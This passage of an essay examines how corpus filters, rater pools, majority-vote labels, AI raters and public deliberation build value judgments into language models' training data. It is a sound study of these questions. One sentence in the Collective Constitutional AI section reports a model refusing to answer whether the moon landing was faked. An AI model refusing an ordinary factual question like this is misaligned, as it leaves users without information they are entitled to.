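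Filters are only part of the reason the dialect is rare. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online. The readers judged that 51% of the C4 pages in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. A developer who relaxed the filter would therefore recover a good deal of imitation along with some real speech.

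### What the missing text does to a model

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the corpus at a time. They measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google service that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, obscenity and threats. Google recommends a threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals. On a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, a threshold of 0.9 removes 5% of the text and a threshold of 0.3 removes 39%.

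The researchers trained the models further on each task, then tested them on question answering. The table gives the percentage change in score compared with a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Filter | Text kept | Biomedical questions | Questions about books | Average of all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, lenient | 91% | +6.1 | −2.2 | +2.5 |
| Quality, strict | 46% | +1.7 | −6.7 | +0.7 |
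| Toxicity, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −3.0 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.5 | −1.4 | −2.7 |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +0.7 | +3.8 | +1.7 |

Stricter toxicity filters made models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Removing the *least* toxic pages instead produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity. Quality filters made models better at most tasks but also more toxic. One reason may be that text can be both high-quality and toxic. Books scored high on both measures, since novels contain good prose as well as swearing and sex.

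So a developer's filtering threshold changes the model as well as the corpus, although most of the changes are only a few percent. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. They also used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the toxicity of the models' output. The tradeoff between avoiding abuse and recognising it still seems real, because the recognition tests used other people's labels, and later work on training with toxic text is consistent with it.

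It is harder to tell whether a model trained on less of a dialect understands it less well. Dodge and colleagues call worse understanding a direct consequence of the filtering but did not test it, and *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) repeats the expectation. It is plausible, since removing text about dangerous biology does reduce what a model knows about it. More directly, Longpre's team cites experiments in which methods for making models less toxic, including filtering, left the models worse at predicting the writing of under-represented communities. None of this work measures how much worse a current chatbot serves a speaker of the dialect.

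Such a measurement would need to test how well a model understands African American English. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. The risk for these users is that a model will not understand them, and counting how often it writes in the dialect would not detect that.

The political content of training text affects models too. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, after removing hateful posts. They then used each model's reactions to 62 political statements to give it a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. Left-leaning text generally moved a model to the left and right-leaning text to the right. In the most extreme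 case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller, and more text or longer training did not push the models to either extreme.

The team also trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. On hate against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9% and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0%. On hate against white people, the left-leaning version scored 86.2% and the right-leaning one 86.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models protect minorities better and right-leaning ones protect dominant groups better, but the pattern is not consistent, since the right-leaning Reddit version did worst of all on hate against men. A difference of 1.9 points could mean 19,000 more mistakes on a platform that checked a million posts. Of all these experiments, this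 one comes closest to measuring an effect on people, but the researchers tested the classifiers on stored examples, not on a platform with users.

The experiment also differs from filtering in that Feng's team added text they had picked for its politics, whereas a quality filter changes the political balance only by accident, if at all.

### Whether post-training removes the slant

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort samples from open corpora into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. They classified 3.8% of the Dolma 3 sample as left-leaning and 2.2% as right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four pretraining corpora they examined, by factors of 1.7 to 2.6. The true factors may be higher, because the models missed left-leaning documents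 more often than right-leaning ones.

Different teams built these corpora with different filters, yet the corpora favoured the same side on each of eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, though the strength of the slant varied on some. Filtering therefore seems to have little influence on which way a corpus leans, and the slant more likely comes from the web pages themselves. There is better evidence that filters remove dialects than that they shape a model's politics.

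Post-training did not correct the political imbalance in Olmo 3. Political documents were rarer in its post-training data, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 among the example answers and by 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. At several stages of training, Ceron's team asked the model about 239 statements from European voting advice websites, wording each in many ways. Its positions leaned the same way before and after post-training.

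Across the models in the study, positions on the eight issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in the models' own training data. This is not strong evidence that the data caused the positions, because the pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. A model's positions would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well. Ceron and colleagues say they have not established a cause. The experiment by Feng's team is better evidence of one, because it changed only the text.

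We can learn little from Olmo 3's post-training about companies that deliberately train for even-handed answers, and some of those companies' models do well on paired prompts. Such training might remove a slant or only hide it. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, refusals of harmful requests partly hid harmful behavior without removing it, but Ceron's team did not run a similar test on political positions.

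There is evidence that later training weakens the effects of other properties of the corpus without ending them. Longpre's team trained models on text from different years, then trained them further on examples from the same period as the test. Each year's gap between the pretraining text and the test still lowered scores by about 0.4 points. A year's gap between the later training data and the test had a much larger effect, lowering scores by 2.8 points.

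### Filters chosen for their test scores

Developers can say in their defence that they don't set out to favour anyone's writing. They try several filters, train a small model on the result of each, and keep the filter whose model does best on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Better benchmark scores look like a clear epistemic reason to choose a filter.

There is good evidence that quality filtering works. In Longpre's experiment, the lenient quality filter raised scores in most subjects even though it removed 9% of the text. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a filter that deletes poor lines within a page. A small model trained on the filtered text did as well as one trained on the unfiltered text, or slightly better, on HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests predictions of how an everyday scene continues. A developer who ignored such results would have to justify choosing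 a worse model.

But a higher benchmark score does not always mean a better model. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained French and English models on pages that a classifier had rated for clarity, accuracy, grammar and general usefulness. Another language model judged that these models wrote better than comparable ones, yet their benchmark scores were lower. The team then trained the models further on a mixture that included the test questions. The models' scores became competitive, but their writing got somewhat worse. Ordinary filtering can also raise scores this way, though to a lesser degree, because copies of test questions circulate on the web and, as Godey and colleagues found, quality classifiers tend to rate them very highly.

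Even if developers removed every leaked question, they would still have to decide what the benchmarks should test. Deas's team points out that common benchmarks come from sources such as academic exams and descriptions of videos, and are unlikely to contain any African American Language. A filter could therefore remove every page in the dialect without lowering a model's benchmark scores. Researchers wrote many of these tests to compare models, and exam questions suit that purpose because they have agreed answers and a computer can mark them. Those are sensible reasons, but they are unrelated to how many people need help with a tenancy agreement and describe their problem in dialect.

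The best choice of quality filter varies even among existing benchmarks. According to Longpre's figures, a developer building a tool for doctors should use the lenient quality filter, while one building a tool for readers of novels should use none. Each would have an epistemic reason, given the tool's purpose, but no benchmark can determine whether doctors or readers matter more.

Defenders of neutral data can accept all of this and reply that choosing which tasks a model should be good at is like choosing to study malaria. This reply works for a company that sells a medical model and describes it as one. It also protects neutrality of aim, since choosing a filter because it improves scores on exam questions is not an attempt to help one side of a contested question. The reply works less well for a company that offers one assistant to everybody. That company has to explain why exam questions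 should stand in for what all its users need, and it can't do so without saying whose needs count and how much, so its reason for choosing the filter is partly non-epistemic.

The company could add a test of how well the model understands the dialect, as Deas's team suggests. Suppose it already averages 27 tests and adds this one. A filter that gains one point on each of the old tests and loses 20 on the new one would raise the average by a quarter of a point, so the company would keep the filter. If it counted the dialect test twice, the average would fall and it would reject the filter. The scores are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how much weight someone chooses to give the dialect test.

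## Do labels record facts or judgments?

The filters and tests described so far depend on labels. People marked example texts as toxic or harmless, helpful or unhelpful, high or low in quality, and a program learned to do the same. The formula for a filter's threshold is based on the assumption that everyone agrees what "harmful" means. If a trade union and an employers' association disagree about that, they may also disagree about how many mistakes a filter makes, because removing a page is a mistake only if the page was acceptable.

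### Words that describe and evaluate

People who call a comment toxic usually mean that it contains insults, threats or slurs, but they are also condemning it. Philosophers use Bernard Williams's term "thick concepts" for ideas that combine description and evaluation, such as courage and kindness. "Helpful" and "high quality" also express thick concepts. Suppose a landlord asks a model for a letter that will frighten a tenant into moving out. Two raters can agree that the letter does exactly what the landlord asked and still disagree about whether the model was helpful.

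In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova (2018) calls a scientific hypothesis "mixed" if it meets two conditions. It must be an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation, and the definition of at least one of its variables must presuppose a value judgment, whether moral, political, aesthetic or about what is good for a person.

One example is the claim that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with life, or as functioning well, and each measure assumes a different view of what makes a life go well. The choice of measure can change the result. Alexandrova cites a finding that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

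"Stricter filters make a model's output less toxic" is a mixed claim too. Longpre's experiment supports it, but only for toxicity as measured by Google's Perspective service.

Two people could know every word of a comment, who wrote it and how each reader felt, and still disagree about whether it was toxic. This problem differs from inductive risk, which would disappear if a classifier never made a mistake.

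Alexandrova doesn't conclude that scientists should give up mixed claims. Once researchers have settled the value judgments in their measures and methods, they can use evidence to answer the remaining questions. A data team can be impartial in this limited sense if it fixes a definition of toxicity and then honestly counts the examples that meet it, but it can't claim that its reasons for choosing the definition are neutral.

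### Labels as reports about raters

A data team can try to avoid the value judgment by treating a label as a report. "Four out of five adults in a sample from Ohio called this comment toxic" is true or false whatever anyone else thinks of the comment. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be value free?* describes scientists who similarly think their job is to study how people's subjective experiences relate to other things, not to work out what true well-being is.

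The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a general version of this view in 1961. He distinguished appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging things by it, from estimating how far something has the features an ideal requires. On this view, the team estimates how well a comment meets the raters' standard without endorsing that standard.

A label that only reports the raters' opinion is a fact, but it doesn't establish whether the comment is toxic. If all the raters belong to a racist club and call an insult to Black people harmless, the label "harmless" accurately reports their opinion. A developer who uses that label to decide what stays in a corpus must also assume that these raters' opinion is a good reason to keep the comment, and that assumption is a value judgment.

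If a label only records what a rater said, it is also harder to call the rater wrong. When a rater mistakes a dialect word for an insult and calls the comment toxic, the label is still a true record of what the rater said. Researchers can easily confuse what raters said about a text with what is true of it. For example, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares an AI rater's hate speech labels with people's labels. The two matched on 6,772 of 7,838 texts (86.4%), and the paper treats the differences as labelling errors by the AI. They are errors if the aim was to predict what those people said, but if the aim was to find hate speech, the people may have been wrong about some of the texts.

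A team might instead define toxicity as whatever the community calls toxic. Alexandrova objects to the equivalent proposal for well-being because members of a community disagree, and any way of resolving their disagreement relies on values. Dataset builders usually resolve disagreements about labels by majority vote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, and reports that raters disagreed about 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. For 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, every rater chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so they agreed that something was wrong with the post but not on how bad it was.

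### Five raters from two pools

Suppose members of group A call a certain comment inoffensive with probability 0.8, and members of group B do so with probability 0.3. A company draws five raters at random from a large pool and labels the comment by majority vote.

If 70% of the pool belongs to A, the probability p that a randomly drawn rater calls the comment inoffensive is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If 30% belongs to A, p is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45.

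The comment gets the label "inoffensive" if three, four or five raters choose it. There are ways to pick ten different sets of three raters out of five, five sets of four, and one set of five, so the probability is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

With p = 0.65, the three terms are about 0.336, 0.312 and 0.116, which add up to 76%. With p = 0.45, they are about 0.276, 0.113 and 0.018, which add up to 41%. The comment and the opinions of A and B are the same in both cases.

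Hiring more raters makes the label more stable but does not bring the two pools together:

| Number of raters | Labelled inoffensive, pool 70% A | Labelled inoffensive, pool 30% A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 5 | 76% | 41% |
| 25 | 94% | 31% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 16% |

A large panel nearly always reproduces the majority opinion of its pool. If A makes up a share s of the pool, then p = 0.3 + 0.5s, which is above one half when s is above 0.4. With enough raters, the label therefore depends almost entirely on whether A makes up more than 40% of the pool.

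The company could make its pool representative of the country's adults, its product's users or the people whom the comment insults. Each population may contain a different share of A, and statistics can't establish which population the pool ought to match.

The choice of pool matters so much in this example because A and B disagree strongly. If their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.55, five raters would call the comment inoffensive 66% of the time with the first pool and 62% with the second, and the company's choice would make little difference. How much the pool matters in practice depends on how much real raters differ.

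### How much real raters differ

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts and answer questions about their beliefs. They gave no definition of toxicity because they wanted the raters' own reactions. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (correlation −0.51), and these beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Race made less difference. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59.

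A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found the same link with racist beliefs in conditions closer to ordinary labelling. More conservative raters also tended to find posts in African American English more toxic. A company that balanced its raters by race could therefore still get quite different labels depending on their attitudes. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores and found that, for anti-Black posts, the scores agreed better with the ratings of people who held more racist beliefs.

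*ModelCitizens* (2025) provides evidence that members of a targeted group may judge comments more or less harshly than outsiders do, depending on the group. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Giving the targeted group the final say, on the assumption that its members notice insults others miss, would therefore make some labels stricter and others more lenient.

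Preference data raises the same problem for the word "helpful". *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, but they disagreed about which models gave the best answers. One of Google's models ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and one of Mistral's ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people produce noticeably different rankings.

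The study also simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choice seemed to suit the population as a whole better than the choice of a representative 100, but it suited non-white people worse. Even the most popular model was participants' first choice at most 45% of the time when they compared it with three others. All participants spoke English, so the study may understate how much people differ across the world.

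Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in their own languages, to choose between answers that expressed different values. For example, a model might respond to a bereaved user with religious comfort or secular advice. Values varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models covered the values of only 41% of respondents and leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

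Raters can only choose among the answers that models have written for them, which limits the preferences any pool of raters can record. Zhang and colleagues found that on average only 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values, so a religious rater would usually have had to choose among secular answers. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. With this method, whoever defines "diverse" also determines which preferences raters can express.

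### Whose opinions post-training teaches

If post-training teaches a model to please its raters, the model might come to express their opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models' answers to 1,498 American opinion poll questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 meant a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which had only been pretrained, matched liberals (0.774) and very conservative people (0.772) about equally. OpenAI's post-trained text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well, but its score fell further for very conservative people (to 0.661) than for liberals (to 0.721).

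OpenAI's post-trained models best matched the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-paid groups, which partly resemble the young, mostly college-educated raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. The raters' views may have influenced the models, but OpenAI had not published the data behind them, and a post-trained model from AI21 Labs still resembled models without post-training. Santurkar and colleagues also warn developers against simply trying to raise scores for matching public opinion, since a model that matched it perfectly would share the public's prejudices.

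Those models are long obsolete, and newer studies directly examine the reward models that predict raters' scores. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models and found that leading ones preferred text that contradicted racial and religious stereotypes but favored text that fit stereotypes about gender and profession. These opposite tendencies can cancel out, so a model with both can have an average bias near zero.

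A reward model's values come from its raters and also from the pretrained language model that developers usually build it on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma by how much they favour values such as freedom and success over values such as love and family. It traces the differences to Llama and Gemma themselves, which show the same patterns. Choices about the pretraining corpus can therefore affect how a reward model scores answers, even if the human ratings stay the same.

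### When AI systems do the rating

Language models now do much of the rating. Llama rated the sample pages for FineWeb-Edu, and other models grade answers in tests of political even-handedness. An AI rater is cheap, and its user can publish the exact instructions. But its label records how one model responded to one set of instructions, not how any stated group of people rated the text, so a developer needs a separate reason to care about the result.

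One possible reason is that the model predicts what people would say. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with 971 people, who made 43,402 judgments of how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were. When not told whose view to take, the models generally came closest to white and college-educated raters. Post-trained models matched white raters better than Black raters, by an average amount equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings one step on a five-point scale.

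The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. When post-trained models rated offensiveness, instructing them to answer as a Black person made them match Black raters less well, by the equivalent of moving 30% of the ratings one step further away. The models seem to have exaggerated how far Black raters differ from the average. Black raters had scored comments 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised scores by 0.080 across all the post-trained models. Telling these models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039, which seems to have introduced a difference that the women's ratings barely showed, since those were almost exactly average.

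These figures come from three tasks in English, with only about six human ratings per text, so the match for any one group is uncertain. But in models without post-training, the same kind of instruction helped for every group, which suggests that post-training is part of the problem. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that developers should not use such instructions instead of recruiting people from the groups they care about.

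AI raters can also apply different standards for what counts as hateful, depending on which group a comment attacks. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested 126 combinations of a rater and a targeted group, and in 82 of them the rater was significantly stricter or more lenient than its usual standard would predict. A developer who filters data with one of these raters applies different thresholds to insults against different groups, possibly without knowing it.

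### Keeping the disagreement

Several remedies avoid reducing a disagreement to one label. The simplest is to keep every rating, along with information about who gave it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, lists datasets that record raters' age, religion, education or presidential vote. For the comment in the invented example, such a record would show that 80% of A and 30% of B find it inoffensive. These figures improve on a majority label because they don't depend on the mix of A and B in the pool.

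Somebody still has to decide which raters to recruit, which of their characteristics to record and what a filter should do when they disagree. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses detailed data about raters, but to compare its method with others, it counts every toxicity score above zero as "toxic". This treats a rater who was slightly bothered by a comment the same as one who was appalled.

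Another remedy is to train a program to predict each group's ratings separately. This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one unnoticed, but the developer still has to choose the groups and decide whose prediction to follow. The method also treats members of a group as if they agreed. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs reclaimed by the people they target, starts from the hypothesis that members of the same community often disagree about these words.

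*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) models individual raters. Its program learns from past ratings how each person tends to judge comments. A developer then specifies a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. The program draws 100 juries of raters who fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.81 for a version given only the raters' groups and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier.

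In the invented example, on a jury with six members from each group, an average of 6.6 members would call the comment inoffensive, a narrow majority. With four from A and eight from B, the average would be 5.6, a minority. Jury learning makes the choice of jurors visible and easy to change, but the developer still has to make it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they leave open who should pick the jury. For disputed measures of well-being, Alexandrova proposes public deliberation that includes the people affected.

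Developers can check whether the choice of jury changes the results before they argue about it. Alexandrova recommends this kind of check for mixed claims in general, because a result that holds under every plausible definition doesn't depend on choosing the right one. When 16 online moderators each designed a jury for Gordon and colleagues, the juries included 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters, but on average they changed only about 14% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The changes were more common for comments on which the original raters had disagreed. A developer could accept the other 86% of decisions for now and concentrate on the ones that changed, although a jury unlike any the moderators designed might change different ones.

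## Who should make the choices?

If nobody can avoid value judgments about data, the question becomes whose judgments should count. A developer who uses jury learning, for example, still has to pick the jury. Philosophers who study values in science have moved to a similar question. In *The new demarcation problem*, Holman and Wilholt (2022) report a consensus among these philosophers that values necessarily play a role in core areas of research. They propose that philosophers now work out which influences are legitimate.

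Resnik and Elliott (2023), in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, explain that if we let an academic's concern for public health affect how she interprets data on a toxic chemical, we need a reason to stop a manufacturer's scientist from designing a study to protect profits. Douglas's rule, that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not serve as evidence, doesn't supply one, because companies have often biased research through their choice of designs and statistics. Similarly, an AI company could set its spam filter to delete criticism of the company on much weaker evidence of spam than it requires for other posts. This would follow Douglas's rule, since the engineers would not be treating their wishes as evidence, but few people would call the filter legitimate.

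### Any values, if developers disclose them

The least demanding answer is that developers may use whatever values they like as long as they disclose them. Rogers responds to the objection that no single set of values is correct for everyone by arguing that it counts against imposing values through hidden choices, not against choosing data. Developers could announce their policies, revise them as users' preferences change, and compete to serve a community by handling its language well.

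The best objection, from Schroeder's *Democratic Values* (2021), is that disclosure helps only people who can work out how the values changed the result. In 1996 the Global Burden of Disease Study reported that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5% of the world's disease burden. Its researchers had given less weight to health losses further in the future and more weight to losses in the middle years of life, and acknowledged that both were value judgments. Without the two weightings, the share falls to 5.6%. Schroeder has identified more than ten value choices that affected the study's results, and thinks a non-expert could hardly work out how they interact.

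A corpus involves many choices, and disclosing them may not show how they affected a model. For example, a trade union that learns that a filter's threshold was 0.1 can't tell whether the threshold changed the model's summary of research on minimum wages. It learns only that it might have reason for distrust. Schroeder notes that medical schools and journals increasingly ban serious conflicts of interest because they have found that disclosing them doesn't help readers interpret a study.

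People who know that a developer shares their values can avoid this problem, because they can accept the results without tracing anything. The union and the employers' association could each choose a model from a sympathetic company. But most users have no easy way to check a company's values, and Schroeder worries that each side would start to blame every disagreement on values when most come from bad science. If the union's model reported that 10 of 40 studies found large job losses and the employers' model reported 20, both sides might blame values and not check whether one model had miscounted. The two sides would also lose the shared source that made neutral data attractive.

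### Fixed professional conventions

Developers could instead agree on common standards. Everyone would then know what to expect, and it would be harder for one company to adjust a threshold to suit itself. Researchers could also compare English corpora more easily if every corpus used the same cutoff for classifying text as English.

Resnik and Elliott argue that this approach faces a dilemma: a fixed standard is unlikely to serve every audience, but one that varies with the audience causes confusion, because scientists can't fully explain all the ways values affected their work. The first problem also applies to training data, since a children's tutor and an archive of wartime propaganda should not have the same filter.

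Their own solution is to judge research by eighteen norms, including honesty, rigour, control of bias and consultation with the people concerned, and to back the norms with rules and policies. The company that deletes criticism of itself would violate these norms, because it has let a conflict of interest bias its data. The norms are less help when two honest developers disagree about how bad it is to keep a harmful document, because both can be rigorous and open and can consult widely.

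### The public's values

Schroeder thinks scientists should use democratic values when they need to make a value judgment, meaning the values of the public or its representatives. These could come from surveys or from citizens' panels that hear evidence and deliberate. Political philosophers would help exclude racist values and correct values that depend on factual mistakes. Scientists would base their main results on these values, but could publish a second analysis based on others. They would remain free to choose their research topics. According to Resnik and Elliott, Kristen Intemann similarly thinks scientists should use values in ways that serve aims the public has democratically endorsed. In *Respecting Public Investment in Science Through Criteria for Legitimate Non-Epistemic Value Influence*, Korf examines four interpretations of that criterion and finds problems with all of them.

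Schroeder admits that democratic values suit public decisions better than private ones. In one of his examples, a study finds a pesticide safe based on the public's tolerance for risk. Sally, who is unusually cautious about her health, should accept that the government may permit the pesticide, but she has little reason to rely on the study when deciding what to spray in her own garden. Similarly, a publicly chosen filter could be a fair default for an assistant that everybody uses but wrong for a particular historian.

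Paid raters are a poor substitute for the public, because a company picks them and they judge one answer at a time without deciding on any general policy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes their choices as opaque and argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write such principles. The team, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, and could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers removed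 duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything.

To choose among the rest, Huang and colleagues sorted the participants into two groups by similarity of opinion, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. The lowest score among statements in the constitution was 0.723, which a statement would get with about 85% support in both groups. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one backed a statement, about three-quarters of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.38 and be left out.

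*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this process a kind of majority rule. That understates how well it protects a large minority, but fairly describes what happens to a small one. If speakers of a dialect make up 5% of each group, a rule that they all reject and everyone else accepts scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in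 all nine categories. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

On political questions, however, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, so its answers matched those of Americans less closely, by two to three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. This isn't a failure of the method, because the participants had asked for a chatbot that was "as unbiased and objective as possible", which is different from one that shares their politics. Their request is also some evidence that neutrality is a popular goal, even if it is hard to define.

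The experiment left many choices with the developers. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the voting, decided which proposals were irrelevant, and set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They acknowledge that there was no single correct cutoff. Both models were also pretrained on the same corpus, so the public had no say in what the filters removed from it.

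More importantly, nobody asked the participants to trade one principle against another. They agreed on most statements, and on a typical one the gap between those for and those against was about 75 percentage points. But a voter can support both free speech and protection from abuse without saying which should win when they conflict, and the researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts. With a filter, somebody has to resolve them beforehand by choosing a ratio between the two kinds of mistake.

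### When the public is divided

A developer could ask the public for that ratio. Suppose 51% of people say that keeping a harmful document is nine times as bad as losing an acceptable one, and 49% say that the two mistakes are equally bad. The median answer is nine, so the developer of the invented corpus removes 100,000 documents. If two people in every hundred switched from the first answer to the second, the median would be one and the developer would remove 20,000. In both cases, 49% of the public disagrees with the ratio used.

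In *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science*, Le Bihan (2023) considers such divisions a serious problem for democratic values. To trust science, people need to believe both that scientists are competent and that scientific advice serves their interests, and the losing side in a polarised society has good reason to doubt the second. Le Bihan's example is wolf management in Montana, where the elected legislature ordered a reduction in the number of wolves in 2021. A commission nominated by the governor heard public comments and raised hunting quotas around Yellowstone National Park. It was advised by state ecologists, whose models treat individual wolves as interchangeable. Hunters and ranchers had won by democratic means, but people who value wolves as individuals had no reason to think this science served them.

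Deliberation may not solve the problem. Le Bihan cites research in which polarised citizens saw the results of citizens' panels as less legitimate than other people did. People with strong views may consider a compromise hardly better than a defeat.

Le Bihan's objection is convincing about trust, since no vote will make everyone trust a model, but it is weaker as a reason to let someone else decide. If a company chose the ratio alone, the 49% would still lose whenever the company agreed with the 51%, and they would not have had a vote. Schroeder can fairly say that outvoted people at least contributed to the result.

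That reply is least convincing for people who lose every time. Schroeder suggests giving extra weight to minorities that society has excluded, but doesn't specify how much. Suppose 55 of 100 voters want a strict filter and 45 want a lenient one, including all five speakers of the dialect. Each speaker's vote would have to count as more than three votes to change the result. Le Bihan points out that nobody has explained how to set such weights or why the majority would accept them. Filtering out racist values is also difficult, because people who hold them usually give other reasons, such as public safety.

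### The people who bear the errors

Another answer is that the people whom mistakes would harm should decide. They often notice harms that others miss. In HIV research, for example, community advisory boards have commented on both the design of clinical trials and the policies that follow. Le Bihan describes what can happen when the people affected have no say. The United States government set up the National Bison Range in 1908 on land it had taken from the Flathead Reservation in Montana. Elected officials and government ecologists oversaw the herd and, for about a century, shut out the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes, even though people from the reservation had helped save bison from extinction. Even the fence around the range reflected a belief, not shared by the tribes, that nature should be kept apart from people.

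The main difficulty with this answer is that a filter's two kinds of mistake harm different people. Speakers of the dialect suffer if a strict filter removes their writing, and people targeted by abuse suffer if a lenient one keeps too much of it. The two groups have reason to want opposite thresholds, and some people belong to both. A developer who identifies these groups knows whom to consult but not what to do when they disagree. The relevant groups also vary between countries. Rogers notes that discrimination by skin tone is about race in the United States but about ethnicity, caste and class in India, so a list of affected groups drawn up in California may be wrong for Delhi.

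The answer works better when the question is mostly about local knowledge. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a volunteer project called BigScience built a language model with 176 billion parameters, using computing time paid for by the French public. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, including linguists, lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers. The project started with eight of the world's largest languages and expanded some of them into families, such as from Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages. After that, any three people fluent in another language could add it if they promised to choose sources and guide the processing.

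Volunteers and partner groups, such as the African research community Masakhane, identified 252 sources. BigScience defined high-quality text as text "written by humans for humans", without judging its content or grammar. Fluent speakers set the filters' thresholds for each language and could see the effect of each setting as they chose it. They are much more likely than non-speakers to notice that a filter is removing ordinary sentences, so giving them this job was sensible even apart from any democratic reason for it.

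But volunteers are not a representative sample, and more of them came from the United States than from any other country. The corpus covers 46 languages, including Basque and Wolof, but not German or Russian, probably because the choice depended so much on who took part. Control over the sources also couldn't make up for a shortage of text in some languages. The corpus has 485 billion bytes of English but only about 170,000 bytes (roughly a short book) of Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa. Training the model also required more text than the volunteers could find, so 38% of the corpus came from an ordinary web crawl.

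### Values set by law

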